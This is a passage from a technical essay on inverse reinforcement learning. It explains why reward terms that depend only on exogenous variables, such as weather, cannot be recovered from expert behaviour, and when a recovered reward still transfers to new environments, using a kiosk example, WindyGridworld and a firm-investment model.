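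An observer can still learn how the two pitches compare in the same weather, because a bonus that depends only on the weather cancels from that comparison. Let d be how much better the square is than the arcade on a dry day, and w the same difference on a wet day. If the observer assumes that the day's reward depends only on the pitch and the weather, the choices in town 1 are enough to find both:

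after a dry day: 0.5 × (0.9d + 0.1w) = 0.8

after a wet day: 0.5 × (0.5d + 0.5w) = 0

The solution is d = 2 and w = −2. As in the true reward, the square is better than the arcade by 2 when it is dry and worse by 2 when it is wet. The experts' choices don't determine how rewards on a dry day compare with rewards on a wet day. The true reward for the arcade is 2 on both, but the observer could set the difference between the arcade's dry-day and wet-day rewards to any number and still explain every choice.

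If the reward can depend on the act of choosing a pitch as well as on pitch and weather, these two towns leave another ambiguity. Adding any amount c to the reward for standing in the square and subtracting c/2 from the reward for choosing it changes neither keeper's behaviour. This holds only because both keepers have the same discount factor. A third keeper with a different discount factor would remove this ambiguity, as in the kiosk without weather, but would reveal nothing more about g.

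### What a planner may ignore

Four years earlier, Dietterich and colleagues had proved much the same thing in order to remove such terms from a learner's reward. Suppose that the reward is a sum g(e) + q(e,x,a), where q may depend on everything. Their theorem is that the best achievable value with h steps left splits in the same way:

V(e,x;h) = V_exo(e;h) + V_end(e,x;h)

V_exo(e;h) = g(e) + γ E[V_exo(e';h−1)|e]

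V_end(e,x;h) = max over a of { q(e,x,a) + γ E[V_end(e',x';h−1)|e,x,a] }

The proof goes by induction on the number of steps. With one step left, g(e) doesn't depend on the action, so it can stand outside the maximum. With h steps left, the same is true of g(e) and of the expected value of V_exo, because no action changes the probabilities of e'. What remains inside the maximum is an ordinary decision problem with the reward q. A policy that is optimal for this smaller problem is therefore optimal for the original one. (Dietterich and colleagues mention that an unpublished manuscript by Bray from 2017 contains a similar result.)

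As the number of steps grows, V_exo approaches the potential u, so u is the value of the exogenous part of the reward. The theorem is about experts who always take the best action, but it also holds for entropy-regularised experts, because it requires only that adding the same number to every action's Q adds that number to the value. Kang proves this for the softened maximum.

An observer cannot learn the parts of the reward that a planner can ignore, because changing those parts leaves the best policy, and so the expert's behaviour, the same. Ignoring the exogenous part usually helps the planner, because it then normally takes fewer trials to find out how good a policy is. Dietterich and colleagues work out an exception, which arises when the exogenous total tends to be high just when the rest is low. The two then partly offset each other, so removing the exogenous part can make the remaining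 total more variable.

Only the term g can be ignored, not the exogenous variable itself. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez note that a household robot can ignore the weather when doing the laundry but not when mowing the lawn. At the kiosk, today's weather helps to predict tomorrow's, which determines the better pitch. A keeper who ignored today's weather would choose worse, whether or not the keeper liked rain.

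Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez give conditions under which a planner can leave a variable out of the model. The variable must not affect the reward or the endogenous part of the state, and it must evolve independently of the exogenous variables that stay in. They include the reward condition because they want the smaller model to give correct values as well as a correct policy. If only the policy had to be correct, the variable could affect the reward, as long as its contribution were a separate term like g.

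A planner can also assume that g is zero. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) makes the stronger assumption that exogenous factors have no influence on the reward, which is reasonable when the goal is to learn a good policy. In IRL, assuming that g is zero changes the inferred reward. An observer who assumes this will report that the keeper is indifferent to rain, but the keeper would behave the same way if they did care about it.

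### How far the result reaches

Rolland and colleagues state their result for a single variable that depends only on its own past, but the proof also works for a block of exogenous variables that influence one another, as wind, humidity and rain often do. One can treat the block as a single variable with one value for each combination of wind, humidity and rain, and this combined variable depends only on its own past. The observer then can't learn any reward term that depends only on the block, such as a dislike of strong wind that applies only in dry air. If tomorrow's weather depends on yesterday's as well as today's, one can include yesterday's weather in the block. But the expert's actions must not affect any variable in the block. If even one responds to them and in turn affects the others, the argument fails.

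The exogenous variable need not change at all. It could be the size of the town or the kind of licence that the keeper holds. Here P is the identity matrix, and u is simply g/(1 − γ). Each value of the variable then defines a separate decision problem, and every decision problem has its own free constant. The other extreme is a variable drawn afresh at each step, like the weather in the wildfire simulator. Here are the increases in value from the bonus of 10 for the kiosk in four climates, all with γ = 0.5:

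| Climate | Increase on a dry day | Increase on a wet day |
|---|---|---|
| The weather never changes | 0 | 20 |
| Town 1 | 1.25 | 13.75 |
| Town 2 | 3.75 | 16.25 |
| Each day is wet with probability 0.5, whatever came before | 5 | 15 |

The bonus does not affect any choice in any of these climates. A fixed variable does create an extra practical problem. No expert ever moves from one value to another, so the observer needs records from each kind of town to learn even the part of the reward that behaviour can reveal.

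The transition tables in Rolland and colleagues' proof follow the stricter definition of Dietterich and colleagues, in which the next values of e and x are independent draws. Their statement of the result doesn't assume this, and the assumption excludes the shop, where stock moves with demand. But the proof doesn't need it. If a potential depends only on e, its expected next value depends only on the probabilities of e', which are the same whether or not the stock moves with demand. The result therefore applies to the shop too. If the owner enjoys a busy day regardless of what the shop sells, no record of orders will show it. Orders can reveal something about how much profit from sales matters to the owner, because sales depend on the stock.

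#### Deadlines and continuous variables

A deadline doesn't help with an exogenous variable, though it sometimes makes one expert as informative as several. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the one-expert theorem for tasks with a deadline, where the potential may change at every step and must be zero at the end. The expected total of g from now until the deadline is such a potential, so adding g to the reward still leaves every choice unchanged, even if g itself changes over time.

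Cao and colleagues give a condition for when a deadline is enough, but it fails here. For every possible sequence of actions, they calculate the discounted time the expert would expect to spend in each state. The condition requires as many independent results as there are states. But with exogenous weather, every sequence of actions leads to the same expected discounted time in the rain. All the results therefore satisfy one common equation, which leaves at least one fewer independent result than there are states.

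Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem for tasks with a deadline also covers continuous variables such as temperature and river inflow. As long as g is bounded, the expected total of g over the remaining time is still a valid potential.

#### Rewards that depend only on the state

Much of the literature assumes that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. Under this assumption, a single town was enough to show how the two pitches compare, and in some environments a single expert is enough to identify the whole reward. But the assumption can't rule out g, because g also depends only on the state.

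The exact condition that Cao and colleagues give for identifying the reward confirms this. It is the same for a single expert with a state-only reward as for two experts who differ only in patience. In both cases, constants must be the only functions of the next state whose expected value is the same under every action. Any function of the exogenous variable e also has the same expected value under every action, so the condition fails.

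Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) proposed a simpler test, which can give the wrong answer here. It checks whether the states are linked. Two states are directly linked if both can follow from the same earlier state, and a chain of such links should connect all the states. The kiosk passes, because any pitch and any weather can follow any day. But Cao and colleagues show that links are not enough when transitions are random. They also require at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states. The keeper has two actions and four possible next states. Adding pitches or actions would not help, because the probability of rain would be the same for every action, which always leaves one independent action too few.

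#### Other kinds of expert

Rolland and colleagues show that the result still holds if the entropy bonus, a convenient assumption about how people choose, is replaced by any other strongly convex, differentiable function of the policy. A different expression then replaces the term λ log π(a|s) in the formula for the reward, but the observer can still calculate it from the policy alone. Two rewards that fit the same policy share this expression and differ only by a shaping term, as before. The choice of function therefore changes the recovered reward but not the part that is undetermined. Rolland and colleagues say it is an open question whether any of these functions describes real people better.

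The same applies if the randomness comes from private shocks instead. Kang notes that shocks with a nonzero average raise the Q of every action equally, so the choices don't change. The average could also vary with the weather. A keeper who is in a better mood on sunny days, at either pitch, has an exogenous reward term that an observer can't see.

The argument requires an expert who compares actions by their expected total reward. A keeper who also disliked risk might choose the pitch partly to make up for bad weather, and then g could affect the choice.

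Experts who always take the best action reveal less than entropy-regularised ones. Adding g raises the Q of every action by the same amount, so the best action stays the same and the observer still can't detect g. The observer also learns less about the rest of the reward. In town 2, a keeper who always takes the best action would choose the square after every dry day and the arcade after every wet one. From this, the observer can infer only that 0.7d + 0.3w is positive and 0.3d + 0.7w is negative, where d and w are again the square's advantage on dry and wet days. The true values, d = 2 and w = −2, satisfy both conditions, but so do d = 20 and w = −10. Occasional random mistakes don't help if all the wrong actions are equally likely, because how often the keeper takes each one then doesn't depend on how bad it is.

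## How much of the reward can more experts still uncover?

Experts can't reveal an exogenous reward term, but such terms usually account for less than half of what a single expert leaves undetermined. One expert leaves one free number for each state, which makes four for the kiosk. Two of these come from the weather, and more experts can remove the other two if they differ in the right way.

If the exogenous variable e takes m values, the term g(e) consists of m numbers, so the undetermined part of the reward always has at least m dimensions, including the overall constant. In the rank test of Rolland and colleagues, the rank for two experts is therefore at most 2|S| − m, but identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 2|S| − 1.

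When the undetermined part has exactly m dimensions, the observer knows the reward up to a separate constant for each value of e. At the kiosk, the observer then knows everything about the reward except how dry days compare with wet ones, even if the keeper may also care about the act of choosing a pitch.

The number m counts the combinations of the exogenous variables' values, so it can grow quickly when there are several such variables. Suppose a small shop's state includes the day of the week, three kinds of weather and five levels of a wholesale price. That makes 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 combinations, so at least 105 numbers in the shop's reward can never be determined from expert behaviour.

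These counts of free numbers don't measure how much each one matters. The kiosk reward has eight numbers, one for each state-action pair, and exogeneity leaves only two free. One is the overall constant, but the other determines whether the keeper loves or hates rain.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

The calculation below shows how much else about the reward remains unidentified when the experts' environments differ only in the exogenous variable and the discount factor. It follows from the equations of Rolland and colleagues but does not appear in their paper.

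Let the endogenous part x take n values, so there are mn states. Suppose that, given the current state and action, the next values of e and x are independent, and that actions affect x in the same way in every environment. Expert k has discount factor γₖ and transition table Pₖ for the exogenous variable e.

A change to the reward goes undetected if it is potential shaping for every expert. Call expert k's potential vₖ. Setting the shaping terms of expert k and expert 1 equal gives

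vₖ(e,x) − v₁(e,x) = E[F(e,x')|e,x,a],

where F(e,x') is γₖ times expert k's expected potential tomorrow at x', minus the same quantity for expert 1. The left side does not depend on the action, so F must have the same expected value under every action.

Now suppose that actions control x well enough, in the sense that only constants have the same expected value under every action, whatever the current value of e. Then F can't depend on x', and so vₖ and v₁ differ only by a function of e. Putting this back into the definition of F leaves one requirement for each expert after the first:

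(γₖPₖ − γ₁P₁) v₁(·,x') must be the same list of numbers for every x'.

Here v₁(·,x') is the list of the m potentials at x', one for each value of e. At one value of x' this list can be anything, which gives m free numbers. At each of the other n − 1 values, it can differ from the first list only in directions that all the matrices γₖPₖ − γ₁P₁ turn into zero. If R is the rank of these matrices stacked under one another, there are m − R such directions. Therefore

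free directions = m + (n − 1)(m − R).

Exogeneity forces the first term. The second term is what better data could remove, and it disappears when R = m.

Two experts who differ only in patience give the single matrix (γ₂ − γ₁)P. This matrix has rank m exactly when P is invertible, and then two experts reveal as much as any number could. Invertibility means that today's value of e carries enough information about tomorrow's. If e is drawn afresh at each step, the rows of P are identical, so P has rank 1 and is not invertible.

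R can't reach m if all the experts have the same discount factor, because every row of Pₖ − P₁ sums to zero. R is therefore at most m − 1, which leaves at least n − 1 extra directions. These are the potentials that depend only on x. Such a potential gives the same shaping term in every environment, because x responds to actions in the same way everywhere and all the experts discount equally. Removing it requires an expert with a different discount factor or an environment where x behaves differently.

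### Which second keeper helps most

The kiosk has four states, so two keepers would identify the reward up to a constant if the rank were 7. Exogenous weather limits it to 6. Whether the observer gets that far depends on which two keepers are available:

| Keepers observed | Rank | Free directions |
|---|---|---|
| Towns 1 and 2, both with γ = 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Town 1, with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25 | 6 | 2 |
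| Towns 1 and 2, both with γ = 0.5, but in town 2 the chosen pitch is taken one day in five | 6 | 2 |
| A town where the weather is drawn afresh every day, with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25 | 5 | 3 |
| Town 1, with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, but after a wet day both choices lead to the arcade | 5 | 3 |

We learn less about the reward from the original pair, in towns 1 and 2, than from two keepers in the same town who differ in patience. For the original pair, the matrix γ(P₂ − P₁) has two identical rows, (−0.1, 0.1), so R is 1. The extra free direction is the ambiguity between standing in the square and choosing it, which a difference in patience would remove. This ambiguity is potential shaping on the pitch. Both keepers halve the value of tomorrow's rewards, so a penalty of c/2 for choosing the square cancels a gain of c from standing there the next day.

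In the third row, both keepers are equally patient, but the keeper in town 2 sometimes finds the chosen pitch occupied and has to use the other one. Choosing the square now raises the chance of standing there from 0.2 to 0.8, and not from 0 to 1. The discounted gain is 0.5 × 0.6c = 0.3c, which no longer cancels the cost of c/2. (The formula above doesn't cover this case, because the endogenous variable behaves differently in the two towns, but solving the equations directly gives the rank in the table.)

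The fourth row shows why P has to be invertible. If today's weather doesn't help predict tomorrow's, the keeper faces the same chance of a wet day every day. The observer learns how much better the square is than the arcade on average, but not on dry days and wet days separately. If half of all days are wet, a square that is better by 2 when dry and worse by 2 when wet produces the same choices as a square that is always as good as the arcade. A keeper in a drier climate would weight dry and wet days differently, which would help the observer separate them.

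In the last row, the keeper has no real choice after wet days. The observer can learn about the pitches only from choices after dry days, and learns just one weighted average from them, with weight 0.9 on tomorrow being dry and 0.1 on its being wet. Actions affect the pitch in this town, but too rarely for the observer to learn everything that could be learned.

A third keeper can fill such gaps. Adding a less patient keeper to the original pair raises the rank to 10. Identification with three experts would require a rank of 11, and adding more keepers cannot make up the difference.

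### Four winds and four experts

Rolland and colleagues observed the same pattern on a larger scale but did not derive it. Their WindyGridworld adds wind to the 100-square grid described earlier. After each move, the wind carries the agent one more square in one of four directions, drawn independently at each step. The state consists of the position and the wind, which makes 400 states. The reward is the same as on the grid without wind, so it depends on the position and the move but not on the wind.

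Rolland and colleagues gave each expert a different random distribution of wind directions and calculated how many dimensions of the reward remained undetermined. The number fell with each added expert up to the fourth, but further experts did not reduce it. The reward was still not identified, although this alone does not prevent a recovered reward from working under other winds. They conjectured that the limit of four experts was related to how many values the wind can take.

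The formula above shows that it does, if all the experts have the same discount factor and the wind in the current state is the one that moves the agent. Here m is 4 and n is 100. Since each wind is independent of the last, all four rows of Pₖ are the same list of probabilities, pₖ. Each expert after the first therefore contributes only one new row to the stacked matrices, proportional to pₖ − p₁. (The moves also have to control the position well enough. Because the next wind does not depend on the current one, it is sufficient that they do so when all four winds are taken together, and the walls ensure this.)

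| Experts with different winds | R | Free directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 400 |
| 2 | 1 | 301 |
| 3 | 2 | 202 |
| 4 | 3 | 103 |
| 5 | 3 | 103 |

The second, third and fourth experts each remove 99 directions, and the fifth removes none. A wind distribution has four probabilities that add up to one, so three numbers determine it. Once the observer has seen four sufficiently different distributions, any fifth is a weighted combination of them, so the difference p₅ − p₁ adds no new information.

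The agent chooses its move before it knows the next wind, so its choice depends on the value of the square where it lands, averaged over the four winds. Experts in different places average the same four values with different weights. Four experts give four independent averages, and any further average can be calculated from those.

The 103 remaining directions come from 100 potentials on the position, one for each square, and 4 terms for the wind. The total is 103 rather than 104 because both groups contain the overall constant. The wind terms are the exogenous part. The position potentials remain because the position responds to the current wind and the move in the same way for every expert, and all the experts are equally patient.

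A fifth expert with a different discount factor would therefore be much more useful. This expert contributes the row γ₅p₅ − γ₁p₁, whose entries sum to γ₅ − γ₁. Every combination of the earlier rows sums to zero, so the new row is independent of them. R rises to 4, and the number of free directions falls from 103 to 4. Adding one less patient expert reveals 99 numbers that no amount of additional wind data could reveal.

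Differences in discount factor alone are not enough either. Two experts who differ only in their discount factors leave 301 directions free, as do two experts who differ only in their winds. Because P has rank 1, the observer needs both kinds of variation, and at least five experts, to reach the minimum of 4 free directions.

These counts may not describe the experiment exactly, because Rolland and colleagues do not make clear whether the wind in the current state or the newly drawn wind carries the agent. If the new wind does, the same move would affect the position differently under different wind distributions. The experts would then generally no longer share the position potentials, and the counts would change. The experiment levelled off at exactly four experts, which fits the first reading.

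An extra environment can also be redundant when nothing in it is exogenous. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) studies a teacher who gives feedback to an agent that is learning a reward. It compares two grids with the same two features but different layouts. Even unlimited feedback in the second layout fails to rule out any reward that is still possible after feedback in the first, and it leaves others possible as well. A teacher who has already covered the first layout would therefore rule out nothing more by adding the second.

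### A firm and its productivity

The other exogenous variable that Rolland and colleagues tested comes from economics. Their Strebulaev-Whited environment, named after Ilya Strebulaev and Toni Whited, who described the model in 2012, is a standard model of how a firm invests. The state consists of the firm's capital k, such as its machines and buildings, and its productivity z. Each period the firm chooses a rate of investment a. Part of the old capital wears out at a rate δ, and the new capital is

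k' = (1 − δ)k + ak.

Productivity is exogenous. Its logarithm keeps a fraction ρ of its current value and receives a random shock with standard deviation σ:

ln z' = ρ ln z + ε.

High productivity makes capital more useful, so the firm considers productivity when it invests, but its investment doesn't change future productivity. An exogenous reward term could be a subsidy that the government pays in bad years, whatever the firm's size.

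Rolland and colleagues replaced the original model's continuous capital and productivity with 20 values each, giving 400 states, and allowed 20 rates of investment. They compared two environments, one with σ = 0.02 and the other with σ = 0.04. The rank was 552, well short of the 799 needed to identify the reward up to a constant, which left 800 − 552 = 248 directions free.

The 8,000 equations outnumber the 800 unknowns, but most of the equations repeat one another, so counting them would not have revealed the problem.

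Exogeneity makes only 20 of the 248 free directions unavoidable, one for each level of productivity. The paper does not break down the other 228. If both firms discount the future equally, some of these must be potentials on capital, because capital follows the same rule in both environments. Under such a potential, a firm might value each machine it already owns more highly and find each machine it will own next year correspondingly more expensive, so its investment decisions would not change. There are 20 levels of capital, so these potentials account for 19 directions beyond the overall constant.

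The formula may explain the rest. With m = n = 20, it gives 20 + 19 × (20 − R) free directions, which equals 248 when R = 8. The two productivity processes would then differ in only 8 independent ways, although up to 19 are possible when the firms are equally patient. This is a conjecture from the arithmetic, and about one number in 19 would have fitted by chance. It also assumes that the firm's choices control its capital well enough. The rank calculation may also have treated very small differences between the two processes as zero.

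If the conjecture is right, most of the uncertainty in this experiment came from the choice of environments. Firms with more varied productivity processes could reduce the 248 free directions to 39, and firms that also differed in their discount factors could reduce them to 20. Rolland and colleagues instead assumed a particular form for the reward, which removed all the uncertainty.

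## When does a recovered reward work in a new environment?

An observer who can't determine the whole reward may still be able to use the one they recover. A machine trained on it only needs to learn the right policy, and many wrong rewards lead to the right policy. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward that fits two observed experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if watching a third expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

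### The transfer condition

Any reward that fits both experts differs from the true one by a change that is potential shaping in both of their environments. If observing a third expert would reveal nothing more about the reward, every such change is also potential shaping in the third environment, so it doesn't affect the best policy there. If a third expert could rule out one of these changes, that change must alter the third expert's policy. Adding it to the true reward then gives a reward that fits the first two experts but leads to a worse policy in the third environment.

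This becomes a test on two matrices. Two experts leave 2|S| minus the rank of their matrix as free directions, and three experts leave 3|S| minus the rank of theirs. The third expert adds nothing when these two numbers are equal, which means that

rank for experts 1 and 2 = rank for experts 1, 2 and 3 − |S|.

The third expert need not exist, because the matrices contain only transition probabilities and discount factors. An observer who knows how the new environment works can therefore check the condition before training anything there. If the condition fails, some of the rewards that fit the experts' behaviour will lead to a suboptimal policy in the new environment, though the one the observer recovered may still work.

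With only one observed expert, a recovered reward rarely transfers exactly. One expert's space of shaping terms has |S| dimensions in every environment, so the first environment's space can lie inside the second's only if the two spaces are identical. This is why the reward fitted to town 1 alone gave the wrong choices in town 2.

The matrix for the two original kiosk keepers, in towns 1 and 2 with γ = 0.5, has rank 5. Suppose we want to use their reward in a third town with a different climate and the same discount factor. The matrix for all three keepers has rank 9, and 9 − 4 = 5, which equals the rank for the first two, so any reward that fits those two also works in the third town. If the third keeper is less patient, with γ = 0.25, the rank is 10, and 10 − 4 = 6, which does not equal 5, so the condition fails.

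The failure arises because the observed behaviour doesn't separate the reward for standing in the square from the reward for choosing it. Neither observed keeper's behaviour can rule out a reward that is 4 higher for standing in the square and 2 lower for choosing it. In town 1 after a dry day, a keeper with γ = 0.25 chooses the square with probability 0.60 under the true reward but 0.35 under the altered one, because this impatient keeper values tomorrow's extra 4 at only 1, which is less than the 2 lost today.

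If e stays exogenous in the new environment, the reward term g(e) never causes such a failure, because it is potential shaping there. So once the experts' behaviour has revealed everything in the reward except g, the recovered reward works in any such environment, even if the climate, the discount factor and the rules for the endogenous variables are all new.

### New discount factors

Rolland and colleagues prove that two experts who differ only in their discount factors are enough to predict a third with yet another discount factor, if the transition table of at least one action commutes with the tables of all the others. Two actions commute if taking them in either order leads to the same probabilities for the state two steps later.

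The simplest action of this kind leaves the state exactly as it is. One can then work out what the two experts leave undetermined. Let f be a change to the reward that neither expert's behaviour can rule out, and let v₁ and v₂ be its potentials for the two discount factors. For the action that changes nothing, the shaping terms are (1 − γ₁)v₁ and (1 − γ₂)v₂, so both must equal the same function h of the state. Putting v₁ = h/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ = h/(1 − γ₂) into the equations for any other action a gives

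Tₐh = h.

The function f equals h, and no action can change the expected value of h. With a third discount factor γ₃, h is still potential shaping, with potential h/(1 − γ₃), so it doesn't affect the third expert's choices.

The result can fail without a commuting action, as in the earlier three-state example. There, two experts with different discount factors give a matrix of rank 4, which leaves two free directions. With a third discount factor, the rank is 8. The condition requires the first rank to be 3 less than the second, but it is 4 less, so some reward that fits the first two experts gives the third the wrong policy.

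We can construct such a reward. In the example, the current action has no effect on the chance of being in state 3 at the next step, but it changes the chance two steps later by 2 to 4 percentage points. Now change the reward as follows:

The expression is the sum of three terms: 1 if the current state is state 3 and 0 otherwise, −(γ₁ + γ₂) times the probability of being in state 3 at the next step, and γ₁γ₂ times the probability of being there two steps later.

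For an expert with discount factor γ, a payment made one step before an event is worth 1/γ times as much as the same payment made when the event happens. Apart from amounts that no choice can affect, the whole change is therefore worth as much as a reward of

(1 − γ₁/γ)(1 − γ₂/γ)

for each visit to state 3. This is zero if γ equals γ₁ or γ₂, so neither observed expert reacts to it. If γ₁ = 0.5, γ₂ = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, it is 0.32, and the third expert has a reason to steer towards state 3. One unit of this change would hardly alter the third expert's policy, but the observed behaviour is equally compatible with a thousand units.

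### Three tests of transfer

Rolland and colleagues tested the condition in the two environments with exogenous variables described in the last section. In WindyGridworld, they fitted a reward to four experts with different wind distributions and used it to train an agent under a new distribution. The recovered reward was wrong, but the policy learned from it matched the one learned from the true reward.

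Four experts are enough to recover a reward that works under any wind. They leave the 103 free directions counted in the last section, and a fifth expert with another wind distribution removes none of them. Changing the reward along these directions therefore doesn't affect the optimal behaviour under any wind. The same reward should fail for a less patient agent, because adding a less patient expert would reduce the 103 directions to 4, but the tests did not include this case.

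In the second test, the two experts had the same wind distribution but different discount factors, and the new agent had a third. The policies matched again, even though the actions on the grid do not quite commute because of the walls, so a commuting action is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of transfer. These two experts leave 301 of the 1,600 numbers in the reward free, by the count in the last section. A third discount factor γ₃ adds only the matrix (γ₃ − γ₁)P, which is a multiple of the (γ₂ − γ₁)P that the observer already has.

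The third test used the model of a firm's investment. Rolland and colleagues fitted a reward to firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, then tested it on a firm whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6, fifteen times the larger value. They report that the transfer condition held and that the firm's policy under the recovered reward matched its policy under the true reward.

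This is the most surprising of the three results, because exogeneity alone does not explain it. Only 20 of the 248 free directions are functions of productivity, which are harmless by the argument above. For the result to hold, the other 228 must be harmless too. If the formula in the last section applies here, every function of productivity with the same expected next value at 0.02 and at 0.04 must also have that expected value at 0.6. This is a strong condition, because the process at 0.6 is so different. The paper does not give the rank with the third environment added, and a calculation that rounds small differences to zero could make the condition appear to hold.

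Each of the three tests compared policies using one recovered reward, while the rank condition covers every reward that fits the expert behaviour. The exogenous variable also stayed exogenous in all three tests, since agents could not affect the wind and firms could not affect their own productivity.

### A dial for the weather

Suppose each kiosk has a dial marked "dry" and "wet". In the towns where we watch the keepers, the dial isn't connected to anything, and they set it at random and choose their pitches as before. In the new environment, the dial works, so the agent chooses tomorrow's weather as well as tomorrow's pitch. The observed keepers need a dial because the theorem compares environments with the same actions.

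With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the agent chooses each combination with a probability proportional to the exponential of half its reward. Here are the results for the true reward and for the one with 10 added on wet days, which fits the observed keepers equally well:

| Agent's choice for tomorrow | True reward | With 10 added on wet days |
|---|---|---|
| Square, dry | 0.53 | 0.013 |
| Arcade, dry | 0.20 | 0.005 |
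| Square, wet | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Arcade, wet | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Dry in total | 0.73 | 0.018 |

An agent trained on the second reward makes it rain almost every day. It averages 1.50 a day under the true reward, while an agent trained on the true reward averages 2.92.

A bonus of 10 is only one possibility. If the bonus for wet days is b, the probability of choosing dry weather is

10.1 / (10.1 + 3.7 e^(b/2)),

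which takes every value between 0 and 1 as b varies. The keepers' behaviour is compatible with every b, so it says nothing at all about how often the agent should make it rain.

The transfer condition detects the problem. Two keepers in town 1 with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25 have a matrix of rank 6. Adding a third keeper whose dial controlled the weather would raise the rank to 11, and 11 − 4 = 7. That keeper's choices of weather would reveal how much the keeper values it, which would resolve the remaining ambiguity in the reward.

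The two rewards can lead to different behaviour even when the agent has only partial influence over the weather. Suppose that, for one day only, an agent in town 1 can seed the clouds and raise the chance of rain tomorrow by 10 percentage points, without any reward penalty. It will stand in the arcade tomorrow either way. The agent seeds the clouds with probability 0.49 under the true reward and 0.64 with the bonus of 10.

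The bonus shifts the log-odds of seeding by

γ × (change in the chance of rain) × (u(wet) − u(dry)),

where u is the potential belonging to g. In this case, that is 0.5 × 0.1 × 12.5 = 0.625. A small influence therefore does little harm if g is small as well. But the experts' behaviour sets no limit on g, so we can't call any particular influence small enough to be safe without some other reason to think that g is modest. Calling customers' requests or market prices exogenous "to a first-order approximation" is reasonable when predicting the experts themselves, but it may not be reasonable for an agent that acts on a much larger scale.

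### Which town is better to live in?

Some uses of a recovered reward fail even if nobody gains any new power. An economist may want to know what people would do under different conditions and how well off they would be. Answering the second question requires the values of states, which g changes.

For a keeper starting on a dry day, the original reward makes town 1 better than town 2 by 0.61. With the bonus of 10 on wet days, town 2 is better by 1.89. (The values in the earlier table are rounded, so subtracting them gives 0.60 and 1.90.) Any bonus above about 2.4 would reverse the ranking.

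Welfare comparisons within one climate are reliable. If the town council closed the arcade, the keeper's loss would be the same under both rewards, because the bonus adds the same amount to the value with and without the arcade. Comparisons become unreliable only when the exogenous variable evolves differently in the two situations.

This matters for the financial transaction tax that Rolland and colleagues would like to assess. A recovered reward may correctly predict how small investors, for whom prices are exogenous, would trade after the tax. But the tax would probably change how prices move, and a comparison of investors' welfare before and after the tax would then depend partly on g. This application of the theorem is an inference that the paper does not discuss.

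### Imperfect fits and small changes

The transfer condition assumes that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies the case where the observer has a finite number of demonstrations, so the recovered reward makes the experts only nearly optimal.

The first example has two states and two actions, with a discount factor of 0.9. The expert gets a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action taken in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, so knowing the expert's policies in both environments exactly would identify the reward up to a constant.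 Yet the opposite reward, −1 in state 1, fits the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and, for small β, almost perfectly in the second.

The state in this example can be read as an almost exogenous variable, although Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not describe it that way. At β = 0, the state is a coin toss that no action affects, so an observer can't tell from behaviour which side the expert prefers. A tiny β makes the reward identifiable in theory, but with limited data the observer can still barely tell. The mistake shows up in a third environment, where the agent in state 1 can choose between staying and leaving for one step. Calculated from the definitions with λ = 1, its probability of leaving is 0.34 under the true reward and 0.64 under the opposite one.

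#### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much a second environment helps using the angles between the two experts' spaces of shaping terms. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions that are perpendicular to the first pair, and so on, up to |S| angles. The first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The second is above zero exactly when the spaces share only the constants, which is the rank condition again, and its size also measures how far the spaces are from sharing another direction.

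Suppose that each expert falls short of the best possible result under the recovered reward by at most ε̂. Then a policy trained on that reward in any environment whatever falls short under the true reward by at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the size of the problem. When θ₂ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. The constants can also be very unfavourable. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), so it is a guarantee for the worst case more than a practical estimate.

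This guarantee doesn't apply when there is an exogenous variable e. If e takes m values, both spaces contain the m-dimensional space of functions g(e), so their first m principal angles are zero. The theorem requires the second angle to be positive, but it is zero whenever m is at least 2. Adding experts doesn't help, because the extension to several experts uses the largest second angle among all pairs, and that angle is zero for every pair.

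The kiosk keepers in town 2 with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25 have principal angles of 0, 0, 5.6 and 12.5 degrees. Without weather, the angles would be 0 and 12.5 degrees, and the guarantee would apply.

A weaker guarantee probably still holds. If the new environment keeps e exogenous and meets the transfer condition, the directions at zero angle cause no problems there. The same geometric argument should then work with the smallest nonzero angle, which is 5.6 degrees for the kiosk. The paper does not state this version, but its proof appears to need only that change.

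#### New environments close to the old one

A second bound concerns new environments that resemble the old one. It needs only one expert. If θ_max is the largest principal angle between the expert's environment and the new one, then a policy trained in the new environment falls short by at most

ε = (2/η) × max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max }.

Here D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the observer is willing to consider. This bound still holds with an exogenous variable, since it doesn't require any angle to be positive. If the new agent can slightly influence the weather, θ_max may increase a little, and the bound increases with it. As in the cloud-seeding example, the possible loss depends on both the agent's influence and the size of the reward terms that can't be identified from behaviour. The observer has to assume a limit on that size by choosing D.

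The same two researchers had shown earlier that a reward works exactly throughout a neighbourhood of environments only if it is identified up to a constant. This is consistent with the transfer that remains possible under exogeneity, because a neighbourhood includes environments where every action has some small effect on every variable, and the environments where e is exactly exogenous form only a thin slice of it.

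Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their theory on a windy grid with two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. They varied the wind strength and used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert. Stronger winds made the second principal angle larger, and the recovered reward then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions rearranged. The wind direction was fixed in each environment and was not part of the state, so these tests lacked the exogenous variable in WindyGridworld.

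#### Errors that more demonstrations can't remove

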